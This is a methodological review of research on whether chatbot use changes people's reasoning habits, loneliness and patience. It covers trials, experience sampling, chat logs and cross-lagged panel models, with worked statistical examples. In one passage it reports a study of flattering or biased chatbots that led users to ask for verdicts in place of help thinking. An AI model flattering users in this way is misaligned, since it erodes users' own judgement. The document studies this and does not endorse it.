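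This was a smaller gain in skill. The exam counted towards pupils' grades, so even those who didn't much like thinking had a reason to try. It also came straight after the practice and covered very similar problems, so it couldn't show whether pupils had become less inclined to reason in general.

The practice sessions offer some evidence about whether pupils checked the chatbot's answers. In tests using the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", the plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time. The researchers estimated that access to it raised practice scores by 0.36 on problems where it was always right. Their estimates imply that access lowered scores by about 0.09 on problems where it always made a logical error. Pupils also had their notes and textbook, so many probably copied wrong answers without checking them. But they were still learning the material, and some may have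 checked and missed the mistake. A task that measures checking therefore has to use errors that participants can find.

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui tested memory after a much longer gap. In this 2025 trial, 120 Brazilian business students studied artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the other group 68.5% (d = 0.68).

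The reported statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 students took the final test. Losing more than a quarter of the sample could distort the comparison if different kinds of students dropped out of each group. With 85 students, the confidence interval for d is also wide, from about 0.24 to 1.12. The test also measured what students remembered, and someone can forget what a neural network is but remain as curious and sceptical as before.

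In Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues' small but widely discussed study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Each group kept to one method for three sessions. According to Choudhuri and colleagues' summary, the ChatGPT group showed less activity in networks associated with creativity and cognitive control, remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it.

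Lower brain activity is expected when a machine does part of a task, and it doesn't show a lasting change. The fourth session was more relevant because people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that these people's brain activity did not fully return to normal. But only 18 people took part, including those who switched in the other direction, and the former ChatGPT users had also had less practice writing essays unaided in a laboratory.

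*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) criticises the original study's small sample, large number of comparisons, EEG analysis and lack of methodological detail. It also notes that the results section and the discussion contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately from its essays. If researchers ran 100 independent comparisons and ChatGPT had no effect, they could still expect about five significant results at the usual threshold. With 18 people in each group, an effect would have to be large, with a d of about 0.95, for a comparison between two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The original study measured brain activity and memory but did not directly test participants' willingness to reason.

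### Evidence that AI can preserve or improve reasoning

Bastani and colleagues' other chatbot gave hints without revealing the answer. It raised practice grades by 127%, and pupils who had used it did about as well on the exam as the control group. The confidence interval excludes a loss of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. This chatbot also had the correct solutions, so it and the plain chatbot differed in accuracy as well as in whether they revealed answers. Accuracy is probably the less important difference, because the plain chatbot's logical errors in practice had little further effect on pupils' scores on the matching exam problems.

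Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit even with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the rooms allowed AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students in those rooms scored 6.7 percentage points higher (d = 0.27), or about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later they were still ahead by 5.1 points, and their unaided essays were better in style and relevance.

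On the first test, 17.5% of students in the AI group broke the rules, compared with 4.9% of the other students. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the initial gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the better essays a week later.

Barcaui's result has the opposite sign, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The trials differed in several ways. Contractor and Reyes's students all had to write an essay under supervision, which may have kept them working on the material. They also spent more of their time reading when AI did some of the drafting, and they took the later test after one week instead of six.

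How students used the AI may also matter. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had it write for them produced much better essays at first, but the advantage had disappeared a week later when they wrote alone. The estimated advantage persisted more among students who had it explain things, although many of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Students chose how to use the AI, so this difference may reflect more motivated students asking for explanations.

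Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, which showed an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of the gains came from AI that coached the learner, while the losses often came from AI that could do the practice for them. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable difference between shorter and longer interventions. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mostly among students who seemed to have outsourced the homework. They also cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library less well with an AI assistant.

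The evidence on skill is mixed but mildly positive on average, which doesn't show that inclination follows the same pattern. A student who learns more biology with a chatbot's help could still become less willing to read a biology textbook without it. Contractor and Reyes's students enjoyed the learning task more when they had AI (by 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 10), which might make them keener to learn in general or only keener to learn with AI.

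Zahra and colleagues came closer to testing reasoning in general. For a semester, 14 students on a statistics course used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". They worked on a problem alone, discussed it with the chatbot, and then reported what had changed in their thinking. Their knowledge of statistics improved, but their scores on the Watson-Glaser test, which covers skills such as recognising assumptions and evaluating arguments, did not change. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement or decline. It also had no control group, and the Watson-Glaser test measures ability rather than habit.

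A different argument is that AI shifts people's effort from producing work to checking it. When Lee and colleagues asked how people had thought critically, 114 of the 319 respondents described comparing AI output with outside sources, and 125 described testing it against clear criteria, such as whether code ran. One teacher noticed that an AI picture for a lesson on hand washing had no soap dispensers, and rewrote her prompt. Someone who checks AI output every day might start to read other material more carefully too.

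These counts may be too high, because the survey opened with examples of critical thinking that included verifying code. Lee and colleagues also draw on an older argument against the hopeful view, from Lisanne Bainbridge's work on automation. She argued that people who leave routine work to a machine and handle only the exceptions lose the practice they need to handle exceptions well. If Ruth only ever reviews ledgers that a chatbot has balanced, she may remain willing to check them but gradually lose the skill to see what is wrong.

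### What a test of inclination would look like

None of these trials measured whether people reason when they don't have to. Testing this requires a task where thinking is optional, a setting without AI, and participants who don't know anyone is scoring their effort.

Wouter Kool and colleagues published a laboratory task in 2010 that comes close. As in the empathy task, participants choose repeatedly between two decks. One deck makes them switch more often between two simple number tasks, but the researchers don't tell them this. Most people come to choose the easier deck more often. Their choices show how readily they avoid mental effort, though switching between number tasks is very different from weighing up an argument.

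A more lifelike version could use phone contracts. Participants hand in their phones, sit in a supervised room and say which of six leaflets they find most appealing and which contract they would choose. The contract that looks cheapest has a steep price rise in the small print. Nobody asks them to find the best deal, and their pay doesn't depend on the choice. The researchers record whether they open the leaflets, how long they read and whether they notice the price rise.

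People in a hurry would skip the small print whatever their disposition, so participants should not be able to leave early by choosing quickly. Contractor and Reyes, for example, did not let their students finish the first session until 50 minutes had passed, however fast they had worked.

The researchers then need to measure ability separately. They could give the same people six new contracts and pay them for finding the cheapest. Suppose a trial has assigned 400 people to use a chatbot for a year and 400 to go without. When paid, 80% of each group find the cheapest contract. Without being asked, 40% of the chatbot group notice the price rise, compared with 50% of the other group. The confidence interval for that 10-point difference would run from about 3 to 17 points. The two groups are equally able, but the chatbot group is less inclined to look. If the chatbot group had also done worse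 when paid, a loss of skill could explain both results.

One choice about phone contracts isn't enough to judge a disposition, since some people don't care about phones. A better test would include several unrelated occasions, such as a café bill that lists an item twice or a petition whose main argument contradicts itself. Participants would have to agree in advance to a study that withholds some of its purpose, and the researchers would owe them an explanation afterwards. In a study with several waves, that explanation has to wait until after the last wave, because anyone who learns that the café bill was a test will check the next bill too.

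## Experience sampling and records of chatbot use

Experience sampling, which clinical researchers call ecological momentary assessment, involves asking people short questions several times a day for days or weeks. It covers more of ordinary life than a staged café bill, which shows what someone does on one afternoon. Fleeson used the method to describe personality as a distribution of behaviours. Chatbot researchers can also link each answer to what the person had just been doing, if they have a good record of that person's chatbot use.

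### Building an experience-sampling study

Researchers usually send three to eight prompts a day to people's phones, for one to three weeks. The simplest schedule uses fixed times. In *Identifying daily-living features related to loneliness*, people rated their loneliness from 0 to 10 at the same five times every day, the first at 8 a.m. and the last at 10 p.m. But someone who expects the 10 p.m. question may put off talking to her chatbot until she has answered it. *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* avoided this by sending eight prompts a day, each at a random time within its own 105-minute block. *Characterizing Adolescent Social Media Experiences and Links to Momentary Affect* compromised by varying its prompts around set times such as 4 p.m. and 7 p.m., with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, so about two-thirds came within half an hour of the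 set time.

Researchers can also send a survey prompt whenever someone finishes a chat. This catches moments that random prompts might miss, but it yields no ratings from evenings when the person didn't use a chatbot. Researchers who want to compare evenings with and without chatbot use need random prompts as well.

Even willing participants miss prompts. In *Daily Peer Interactions and Mood in Black and Latiné Youth*, participants answered about 75% of prompts on average, with individual rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Others never start, as in *Quality over Quantity*, where only 272 of the 509 older adults surveyed took part in the week of experience sampling. Payment helps, but if people earn money for every answer, some will enter any answer to get it.

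### What the ratings show about one person

Suppose Ruth gets five prompts a day for a week. Each time, she rates from 1 to 7 how much she wants to give up on what she is doing, and says whether anything has gone wrong in the past hour. Her average rating measures how much she usually wants to give up, and the spread of her ratings measures how much this varies. Her reaction to setbacks is her average rating after something has gone wrong minus her average rating at other times.

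In the first week, Ruth averages 4 after setbacks and 2 otherwise. A quarter of the prompts follow a setback, so her overall average is 2.5. Eighteen months later, it is 3.0. Perhaps she reacts as before, but half of the prompts now follow a setback because her job has become harder. Or perhaps setbacks are no more common, but she now averages 6 after them. Only the second explanation would mean that setbacks make Ruth want to give up more than they used to.

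A short, intensive period of sampling is called a burst. *Sustained High‐Loneliness States in Persistent Depressive Disorder* had bursts in the first and fifth weeks, and *Improved Sleep and Clinical Outcomes Following a Single-Session Intervention among Adolescents* had ten-day bursts before and after an intervention. To detect a changed disposition, the bursts should be months apart, with the first one before the person starts using a chatbot. They should also fall at the same time of year. If researchers sampled Ruth in a quiet August and then at the end of the tax year, she would look less persistent whatever software she used. A third burst would help distinguish a lasting change from one bad month.

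One person's reaction to setbacks is hard to measure precisely. If Ruth answers 28 prompts in each burst, only about seven follow a setback. If her ratings vary by 1.3 points around her averages, the change in her reaction has a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 0.35 for the change in her overall average. Researchers could detect an increase in her reaction from 2 points to 4, but probably not from 2 to 3.

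### Separating people from occasions

In this invented example, three people report how long they talked to a chatbot on each of three evenings, and then how lonely they feel at bedtime.

| Person | Minutes of use | Loneliness (0–10) | Average minutes | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0, 10, 20 | 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 20, 30, 40 | 5, 4, 3 | 30 | 4 |
| Carol | 40, 50, 60 | 7, 6, 5 | 50 | 6 |

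People who use the chatbot more are lonelier on average, by one point for every ten extra minutes of use. But each person is less lonely after using it more, by the same amount. A researcher who analysed all nine evenings together, ignoring whose they were, would find 0.6 points more loneliness for every ten extra minutes, which matches neither the differences between people nor the changes within each person.

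To separate the two, researchers centre the data, which means subtracting each person's average from his or her own values. Ben's 20, 30 and 40 minutes become −10, 0 and +10. The model then includes both his average and his departure from it:

loneliness = 1 + 0.1 × average minutes − 0.1 × minutes above or below that average

On Ben's longest evening, this gives 1 + 3 − 1, or 3, as in the table.

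Centring removes the influence of anything that stays the same from evening to evening, such as Ben's age or shyness, but not of things that vary. A miserable day at work, for example, might leave Ben lonelier than usual and too tired to chat, even if the chatbot has no effect on his loneliness.

Relief after each chat also doesn't rule out harm over a longer period. Suppose that a year later Anna again chats for 0, 10 and 20 minutes, but her loneliness is now 5, 4 and 3. She still feels better after chatting, but her average loneliness has risen by two points. To see both patterns, researchers should centre her minutes within each burst and then compare the bursts.

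### Missed prompts and altered answers

Missed prompts bias the results most when people miss them for reasons related to the answer. Suppose Ruth is irritated 30% of the time, when she rates her irritation at 6, and calm the rest of the time, when she rates it at 2. Her true average is 3.2. If she answers 90% of the prompts when calm but 50% when irritated, her recorded average is about 2.8. By the second burst, she is tired of the study and answers only 20% of the prompts when irritated. Her recorded average falls to about 2.3, so she appears to have become calmer even though her irritation hasn't changed.

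Records of use can reveal part of this problem. *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* also logged how long people used communication apps. A similar log of chatbot use would show whether people tend to miss prompts during long chats.

Frequent prompts also make it more likely that being studied will change people's answers. *Monitoring Within-Person Dynamics in Adolescents Hospitalized for Acute Suicidal Distress* reports no evidence of harm from repeatedly asking about suicidal thoughts, but harmless questions can still influence later answers. To measure this influence, researchers could randomly assign people to two or eight prompts a day and check whether the groups' average ratings diverge over time.

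### Studies of chatbot users in daily life

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 102 people who already used role-play companions. For a week, participants talked to characters on a platform that imitated Character.AI. They rated their mood with emoji when they logged in, and again five and ten minutes later. They then went a week without using the platform. They completed a depression questionnaire before, between and after the two weeks.

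The researchers sorted participants into four groups based on their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood rose during chats in all four groups, though in the most anxious group the rise could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that companions can bring short-term relief while masking longer-term deterioration.

The evidence for deterioration is weak. Mood declined between the first and sixth days in an anxious group of 12 people, but the researchers tested several stretches of days in four groups, so a chance result was likely. They also report that depression rose again after the week of use in a group of ten people with mild distress (p = 0.04). However, the test statistic they give (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which would not be significant.

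The evidence that the chatbot relieved depression is also weak. Depression fell during the week of use in two groups that started with elevated scores, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and no group went without a chatbot. Since all the mood ratings came from chat sessions, the study can't show whether people's moods would have improved as much after ten minutes of another activity, such as watching television.

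Li, Yang and Bao (2026), in *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, more carefully separated differences between students from changes within each student. On 14 teaching days, 260 Chinese design students reported their AI use and their confidence in their design work, completing 98% of the possible reports. When a student used AI one standard deviation more than usual, their confidence was about 0.04 standard deviations higher on the next teaching day. Higher confidence also predicted slightly more AI use the next day.

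These links are very small and fade quickly. The researchers estimate that one day of heavier use would be associated with only about 0.014 standard deviations more confidence two teaching days later. The students also reported their own AI use, so a student in a confident mood might have remembered using it more productively and for longer.

*GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small randomised pilot of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, found that mood ratings and the wording of messages were more sensitive to the type of programme than general questionnaires on mindfulness and emotion regulation. The chatbot may have started a change that the questionnaires did not yet detect, or it may have affected only people's moods. Zhao and colleagues' deactivation trial also included daily surveys. None of these studies added a second period of frequent measurement months later, which would be needed to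 distinguish a changed disposition from a run of good or bad days.

### Recording how much people use chatbots

The claim about Ruth also requires a record of her exposure. The easiest way to get one is to ask her, but the question must be well designed. *Dual Chain-Mediation of GenAI Chatbots on Loneliness* asked people how often they had used chatbots in the past year, with answers ranging from "never used" through "1 week to 1 month" to "more than 1 year". These answers measure how long someone has used chatbots, not how often. A man who has asked a chatbot one question a month since last winter would score higher than a man who started in October and now talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a night.

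People are also poor at estimating their own use. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their digital media use with logs, mostly for phones and social media. Estimates and logs correlated at 0.38. The average estimate came within 5% of the logged average in 3 of 49 comparisons, and the others were evenly split between too high and too low. Questionnaires about problematic use correlated with logged use at 0.25, so a researcher can't treat a high score for "chatbot addiction" as a measure of hours of use.

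Random errors in self-reported chatbot use make real effects harder to detect. For example, if logged use correlates at 0.20 with a loss of patience, self-reported use would correlate with that loss at only about 0.08. A study using self-reports would then need about 1,350 people instead of 195 to have an 80% chance of detecting the link.

Errors related to the outcome are worse, because they can make use and the outcome appear linked when they aren't. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared phone tracking with self-reports from 495 adolescents. The adolescents' estimates of their use over the past year correlated slightly with symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, but their tracked use did not. Perhaps unhappy people remember more screen time, or judge the same amount to be more.

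Researchers have several ways to get actual records.

| Source | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Chats on a website | Phone apps and other browsers |
| Donated history | One account's saved chats, often over several years | Deleted chats, other accounts and other services |
| Company data | Use of one service by a very large number of people | Other services, and most of life outside the chatbot |
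| Researchers' own chatbot | Every message, sent to a known model | Use of the participant's usual chatbot |

Many services let users download their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people who had obtained them under European data protection law. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes what these files contain, including the time of each message and the model that answered it. Donated histories can also show how much chatbot use varies from person to person. The 36 American undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) averaged 45 sessions each, with a standard deviation of 66.

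The main problem with donated histories is that many people refuse to share them. Of the 139 people eligible for a donation study in *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 completed it. Those who donate may have less to hide. Sehgal and colleagues found that donors and non-donors both had a median of about one ChatGPT conversation every four days, but everyone in that comparison was an established user who took part in online research. People may also write differently if they know that researchers will read their chats. For this reason, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* asked for permission to collect chats only at the end of the study.

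Studies that supply their own chatbot avoid the problem of missing records, but the chatbot may not resemble the one people normally use. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. In the third week, participants' views of it began to converge with their views of their own companions. A study chatbot may therefore be a reasonable substitute for some purposes, though four chats are very different from confiding in a companion every night for two years.

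### Purpose, manner, memory and updates

Two people who spend the same number of minutes with a chatbot can have very different exposure, depending on what they use it for. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially when it was intense. A study that recorded only minutes could not separate these two associations. *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain* (2026) used separate questions about practical help and emotional support. Ruth would score high on the first and perhaps at the bottom of the second.

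The chatbot's manner can also change how people use it. Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed about 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a study of flattering chatbots. People who talked to flattering or biased models were more likely to ask for a verdict on a personal question, such as whether they were being unreasonable, than for help thinking it through. The type of request is therefore partly an effect of the chatbot, and researchers who adjust for it as if it were a fixed trait of the user could remove some of the effect they want to measure.

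Chatbot memory makes exposure even more personal. ChatGPT can save details from one conversation and use them in later ones, so two people using the same model may get different replies to the same question. The difference can grow with use. A companion chatbot that has saved details of a user's divorce influences him differently than it did on the first day.

Companies also update their models while studies are running. Suppose a year-long study finds that heavy users lost 0.4 standard deviations of patience, 0.1 before an update in June and 0.3 after it. The total doesn't measure the effect of either version. The update may have made the chatbot more harmful, or the effect may have been building up anyway, and researchers can't tell which if all the users got the update on the same day. Researchers should at least record the model version with every session. Deng and colleagues avoided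 the problem by running their platform on one dated version of GPT-4.1, but this meant studying a chatbot that would soon be out of date.

### OpenAI's analysis of its own users

Company data can cover far more people than donated data. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users". Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on any day counted as a power user for the rest of the study.

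To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A language model labelled them by answering questions such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If any was positive, the model also answered related questions from a set of 20 more specific ones about the user's messages, ChatGPT's replies or an exchange between them. The researchers kept only the labels and linked them to an internal user number.

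Power users had more emotional conversations than the random sample, but most of the about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came largely from the top tenth, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. A study that samples a few hundred ordinary ChatGPT users could therefore include hardly any of the people most likely to be affected.

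The researchers also offered users an 11-question survey in a pop-up window and received 4,076 responses. They could compare survey answers with labels for only about 400 respondents, who were also power users and spoke mostly English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness, affection or a search for support. This is some evidence that the labels capture something real, but people chose whether to answer. The survey also ran only once, so it can't show whether anyone's feelings about ChatGPT had changed.

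Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each user's daily share of emotional conversations across up to three months of data. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small number sloped upwards. Regression to the mean may have contributed to the downward slopes, because people entered the sample on a day of extreme use. Some of the upward slopes may be noise, since a user with only 14 days of data can easily happen to have a few emotional conversations near the end.

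The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in users' lives caused the increases. For example, someone might start confiding in ChatGPT after a bereavement. They also didn't measure users' dispositions, so even a perfect count of affectionate messages to ChatGPT wouldn't show whether the people who sent them had become more or less affectionate at home.

### Reading dispositions from chats

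Chat histories may go back years before a study begins, so it would be convenient to measure dispositions directly from them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues took about 141,000 messages that their 52 donors had sent between December 2022 and August 2026, and classified the personal questions by whether the user wanted a verdict or help in thinking. Within the same person, the odds of asking for a verdict rose by about 35% a year. At that rate, someone who asked for a verdict in half of her personal questions would do so in about 57% of them a year later.

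This could mean that people became less willing to think for themselves. But the chatbots also improved a lot over those years, and asking for a verdict makes more sense when it is likely to be good. Users may also have learned that a short question works as well as a long one. The personal questions may have changed too, if people began with easy ones and later brought the ones they couldn't resolve alone.

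Ruth's chat history has the same ambiguity. Two years ago she wrote, "I've checked the March invoices and the VAT, what else could be out by 90?" Now she pastes in the whole ledger and writes "find the error". She seems less persistent, but she may have done more of the work herself back then because the earlier chatbot couldn't reliably check a whole ledger. She also has less to explain now if the chatbot remembers how her firm keeps its accounts.

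The classifiers are another source of error. Deng and colleagues used questionnaires to measure mood because people express emotion only weakly in text. Some of Phang and colleagues' labels describe ChatGPT's side of the conversation, so a warmer model could make those labels more frequent even if the user's messages stayed the same. Users would also appear more emotional if their conversations simply grew longer. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flag is enough to label the whole conversation, it will mislabel about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones.

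Before using chat language to measure patience, researchers would have to check it against patience measured elsewhere, at two or more waves. The people whose messages became more impatient would also have to be the ones who became quicker to lose patience away from the chatbot. Showing that impatient people write more impatiently than patient people would not be enough because, as with Anna, Ben and Carol, a pattern between people may not hold within each person over time.

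For Ruth, the timestamps in her records may be more useful than the text. If her accounting software logs when she opens a ledger and her chat history shows when she first asks for help, the time between the two directly measures how long she tries on her own.

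## Panel studies and the direction of influence

Ruth's logs might show that she now asks for help sooner, and her questionnaires might show that she has become less persistent, but together they wouldn't show which change came first. A panel study can help because researchers can check whether use at one wave predicts persistence at the next, and whether persistence predicts later use.

### The cross-lagged panel model

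Psychologists have long used a pair of equations for this, called the cross-lagged panel model. For loneliness and chatbot use, they are:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × use last time + error

use now = c × use last time + d × loneliness last time + error

The coefficients a and c show how consistently people keep their position relative to others from one wave to the next. The cross-effects are b and d. A positive b means that heavier users are lonelier now than lighter users who were equally lonely last time. If b is well above zero and d is close to zero, researchers often conclude that use affects loneliness rather than the reverse.

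Two people who were equally lonely at the last survey may differ in how lonely they usually are. Suppose Lena and Tom both rated their loneliness at 6 in January. Lena talks to a chatbot every day and Tom hardly ever does. If heavy users tend to be lonely people, Lena's 6 is probably close to her usual level, while Tom was more likely having a bad month. By May, Tom is back at 4 and Lena is still at 6. In the model, this difference counts as an effect of Lena's chatbot use, even if the chatbot didn't affect her loneliness.

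A simple example can be used to calculate the size of this false effect. Suppose loneliness and use each have a variance of 1, with 0.6 coming from stable differences between people and 0.4 from temporary fluctuations. The fluctuations in one variable are unrelated to those in the other and are gone by the next wave. The stable parts correlate at 0.5, perhaps because shy people are both lonelier and fonder of chatbots. Neither variable affects the other.

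Use and loneliness are then linked only through their stable parts, so they correlate at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, whether researchers measure them at the same wave or at different ones. Loneliness correlates with itself across waves at 0.60. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, sets out the formula for the cross-effect:

b = (r₁ − r₀ × s) / (1 − r₀²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between earlier use and later loneliness, r₀ is the correlation between use and loneliness at the earlier wave, and s is the correlation between earlier and later loneliness. In the example, b is (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.30²), or about 0.13. The other cross-effect, d, is also 0.13, so a researcher would wrongly report that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. With 400 participants, b would have nearly a 90% chance of being statistically significant, and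 a larger sample would make the mistake more likely.

The same problem appears in real data. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports a test of the model on randomly chosen pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, each pair with a correlation between 0.20 and 0.70. The model gave significant cross-effects for 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. Sorjonen and Melin (2024), in *Spurious prospective effects between general and domain-specific self-esteem*, reanalysed a meta-analysis of 38 studies with 24,668 people and concluded that all of its cross-effects were spurious.

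### Adding random intercepts

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a model that splits each score into three parts:

score = average for that wave + the person's stable level + departure from that level

The two equations then apply only to the departures. For loneliness:

departure now = a × departure last time + b × departure in use last time + error

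Statisticians call the stable level a random intercept. It works like subtracting Ben's average from each of his evenings, but a panel has too few waves for a simple average to be precise, so the model estimates how much of the variation is stable. A positive b now means that when Lena uses a chatbot more than usual, she tends to be lonelier than usual at the next wave. In the example where neither variable affects the other, b is correctly zero.

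Distinguishing stable levels from carry-over takes at least three waves. If loneliness correlates at 0.60 across two waves, people may have stable levels, or they may have no stable level and carry over 60% of any departure from the average. With stable levels, the first and third waves also correlate at 0.60. With carry-over alone, that correlation fades to 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36. Two waves of two measures provide 10 variances and covariances, but a model that includes both stable levels and carry-over has 13 quantities to estimate. Three waves provide 21 for 20 quantities. Cao proves that two waves are never enough and works out when three are. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that estimates from small samples are unstable with fewer than four waves.

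Stable differences between people can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. In one of Cao's examples, one variable raises the other by 0.10, and the second has no effect on the first. Stable levels make up half the variance and correlate at −0.5, and half of each departure from those levels carries over to the next wave. For instance, chatbot use could make people slightly more patient, while generally impatient people use chatbots more. The older model gives about −0.01 for the effect of use on patience and −0.07 for the effect of patience on use. A researcher would conclude that impatience leads people to use chatbots and would miss the benefit.

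### What random intercepts leave unsolved

Like centring, random intercepts remove the influence of anything stable about a person, measured or not, but not the influence of things that change over time. This works only if a stable cause has the same influence at every wave. According to *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders*, shared states that persist from wave to wave can also create false cross-effects.

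The model can also miss effects that fade well before the next wave. If the loneliness caused by a month of heavy use halved every month afterwards, only a sixteenth would be left after four months.

Usami (2026), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, points out another assumption, that people's stable levels are unrelated to their departures from those levels. This assumption would fail if habitually lonely people tended to join the study during an unusually lonely spell.

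The most awkward limitation for research on dispositions is that the random intercept can absorb the change researchers are looking for. Suppose a woman's patience fell by 5 points in her first year with a chatbot, the panel began in her second year, and neither her use nor her patience has changed since. The model treats her lower patience as her stable level, so there are no departures from it to explain. A change during the study is also hard to model if it never fades. Cao shows that if the paths are the same at every wave and some departures carry over in full, the model can't separate those departures from stable levels, however many waves there are.

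### The dispute over which model to use

Some psychologists defend the older model for a related reason. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) describes their argument that many theories are about lasting differences between people, which the newer models exclude from the cross-effects. For example, if years of solitude make people turn to chatbots, an analysis of departures from each person's usual solitude, measured every four months, may miss most of that effect.

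That is a fair criticism of the newer model, but the older model's results are still ambiguous. A positive b in the older model could reflect a slow effect of chatbots on character, the false effect from the worked example, or both, and the model can't separate them. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, found in simulations with realistic assumptions that the older model was very likely to produce cross-effects where none existed and could sometimes underestimate real ones.

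*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that random intercepts are not always necessary, because researchers can often adjust for the confounders they have measured. In the worked example, adjusting for shyness would reduce the false effect from 0.13 to zero if shyness explained the whole correlation between the stable parts and researchers measured it perfectly. If shyness explained only half of the correlation, the false effect would still be about 0.09. *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022) describes this as a choice between assuming that the measured confounders are enough and assuming that the unmeasured ones stay constant and act as the model specifies. Nobody yet has a good list of the traits that lead people to use chatbots heavily, so the first assumption seems harder to defend for now.

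The older model is still useful for prediction. *Is There a Link Between Older Adults’ Frequency of (Face-to-Face and Remote)...*, a study of contact with grandchildren and cognition, ran both models and notes that the older one can still help identify who is at risk of a worse outcome later. A charity that wants to know which chatbot users will be lonely next year doesn't need to know whether the chatbot causes the loneliness. Running both models is also informative, because a cross-effect that disappears when researchers add random intercepts probably came from stable differences between people.

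Hamaker argues that progress depends less on choosing a statistical model than on stating the question precisely, thinking about how fast the process works, and considering other study designs. A study of whether chatbots erode patience over five years needs waves of data collection spread over five years, whichever statistical model the researchers use.

### Loneliness and social chatbot use over twelve months

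*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, reports one of the largest panel studies on chatbots. They surveyed 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year, according to Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt in that period.

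People who felt more isolated at one wave tended to use chatbots more at the next, and people who used chatbots more at one wave tended to feel more isolated at the next. When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about isolation with a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

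Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social chatbot use affects feelings of isolation without changing people's more stable self-image. This is plausible, and would mean the study found a change in something closer to a state than a disposition. Answers to the single question may also be more open to response shift, if attentive chatbots raise the standard by which people judge each other.

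A cross-lagged model without random intercepts could produce the same pattern even if chatbot use and loneliness had no effect on each other. The table shows the formula's results if stable differences between people account for 60% of the variance in chatbot use, 40% in the single-question measure of loneliness and 80% in the broad measure, and if the stable parts correlate at 0.5. For simplicity, a higher score on either measure means greater loneliness.

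| Measure of loneliness | False effect of use on loneliness | False effect of loneliness on use |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Broad measure | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The less stable measure looks more like a consequence of chatbot use, and the more stable one looks more like a cause. Random intercepts would remove this explanation, but the pattern could still arise because people's scores on the more stable measure stay close to their usual level, which makes a real effect on it harder to detect.

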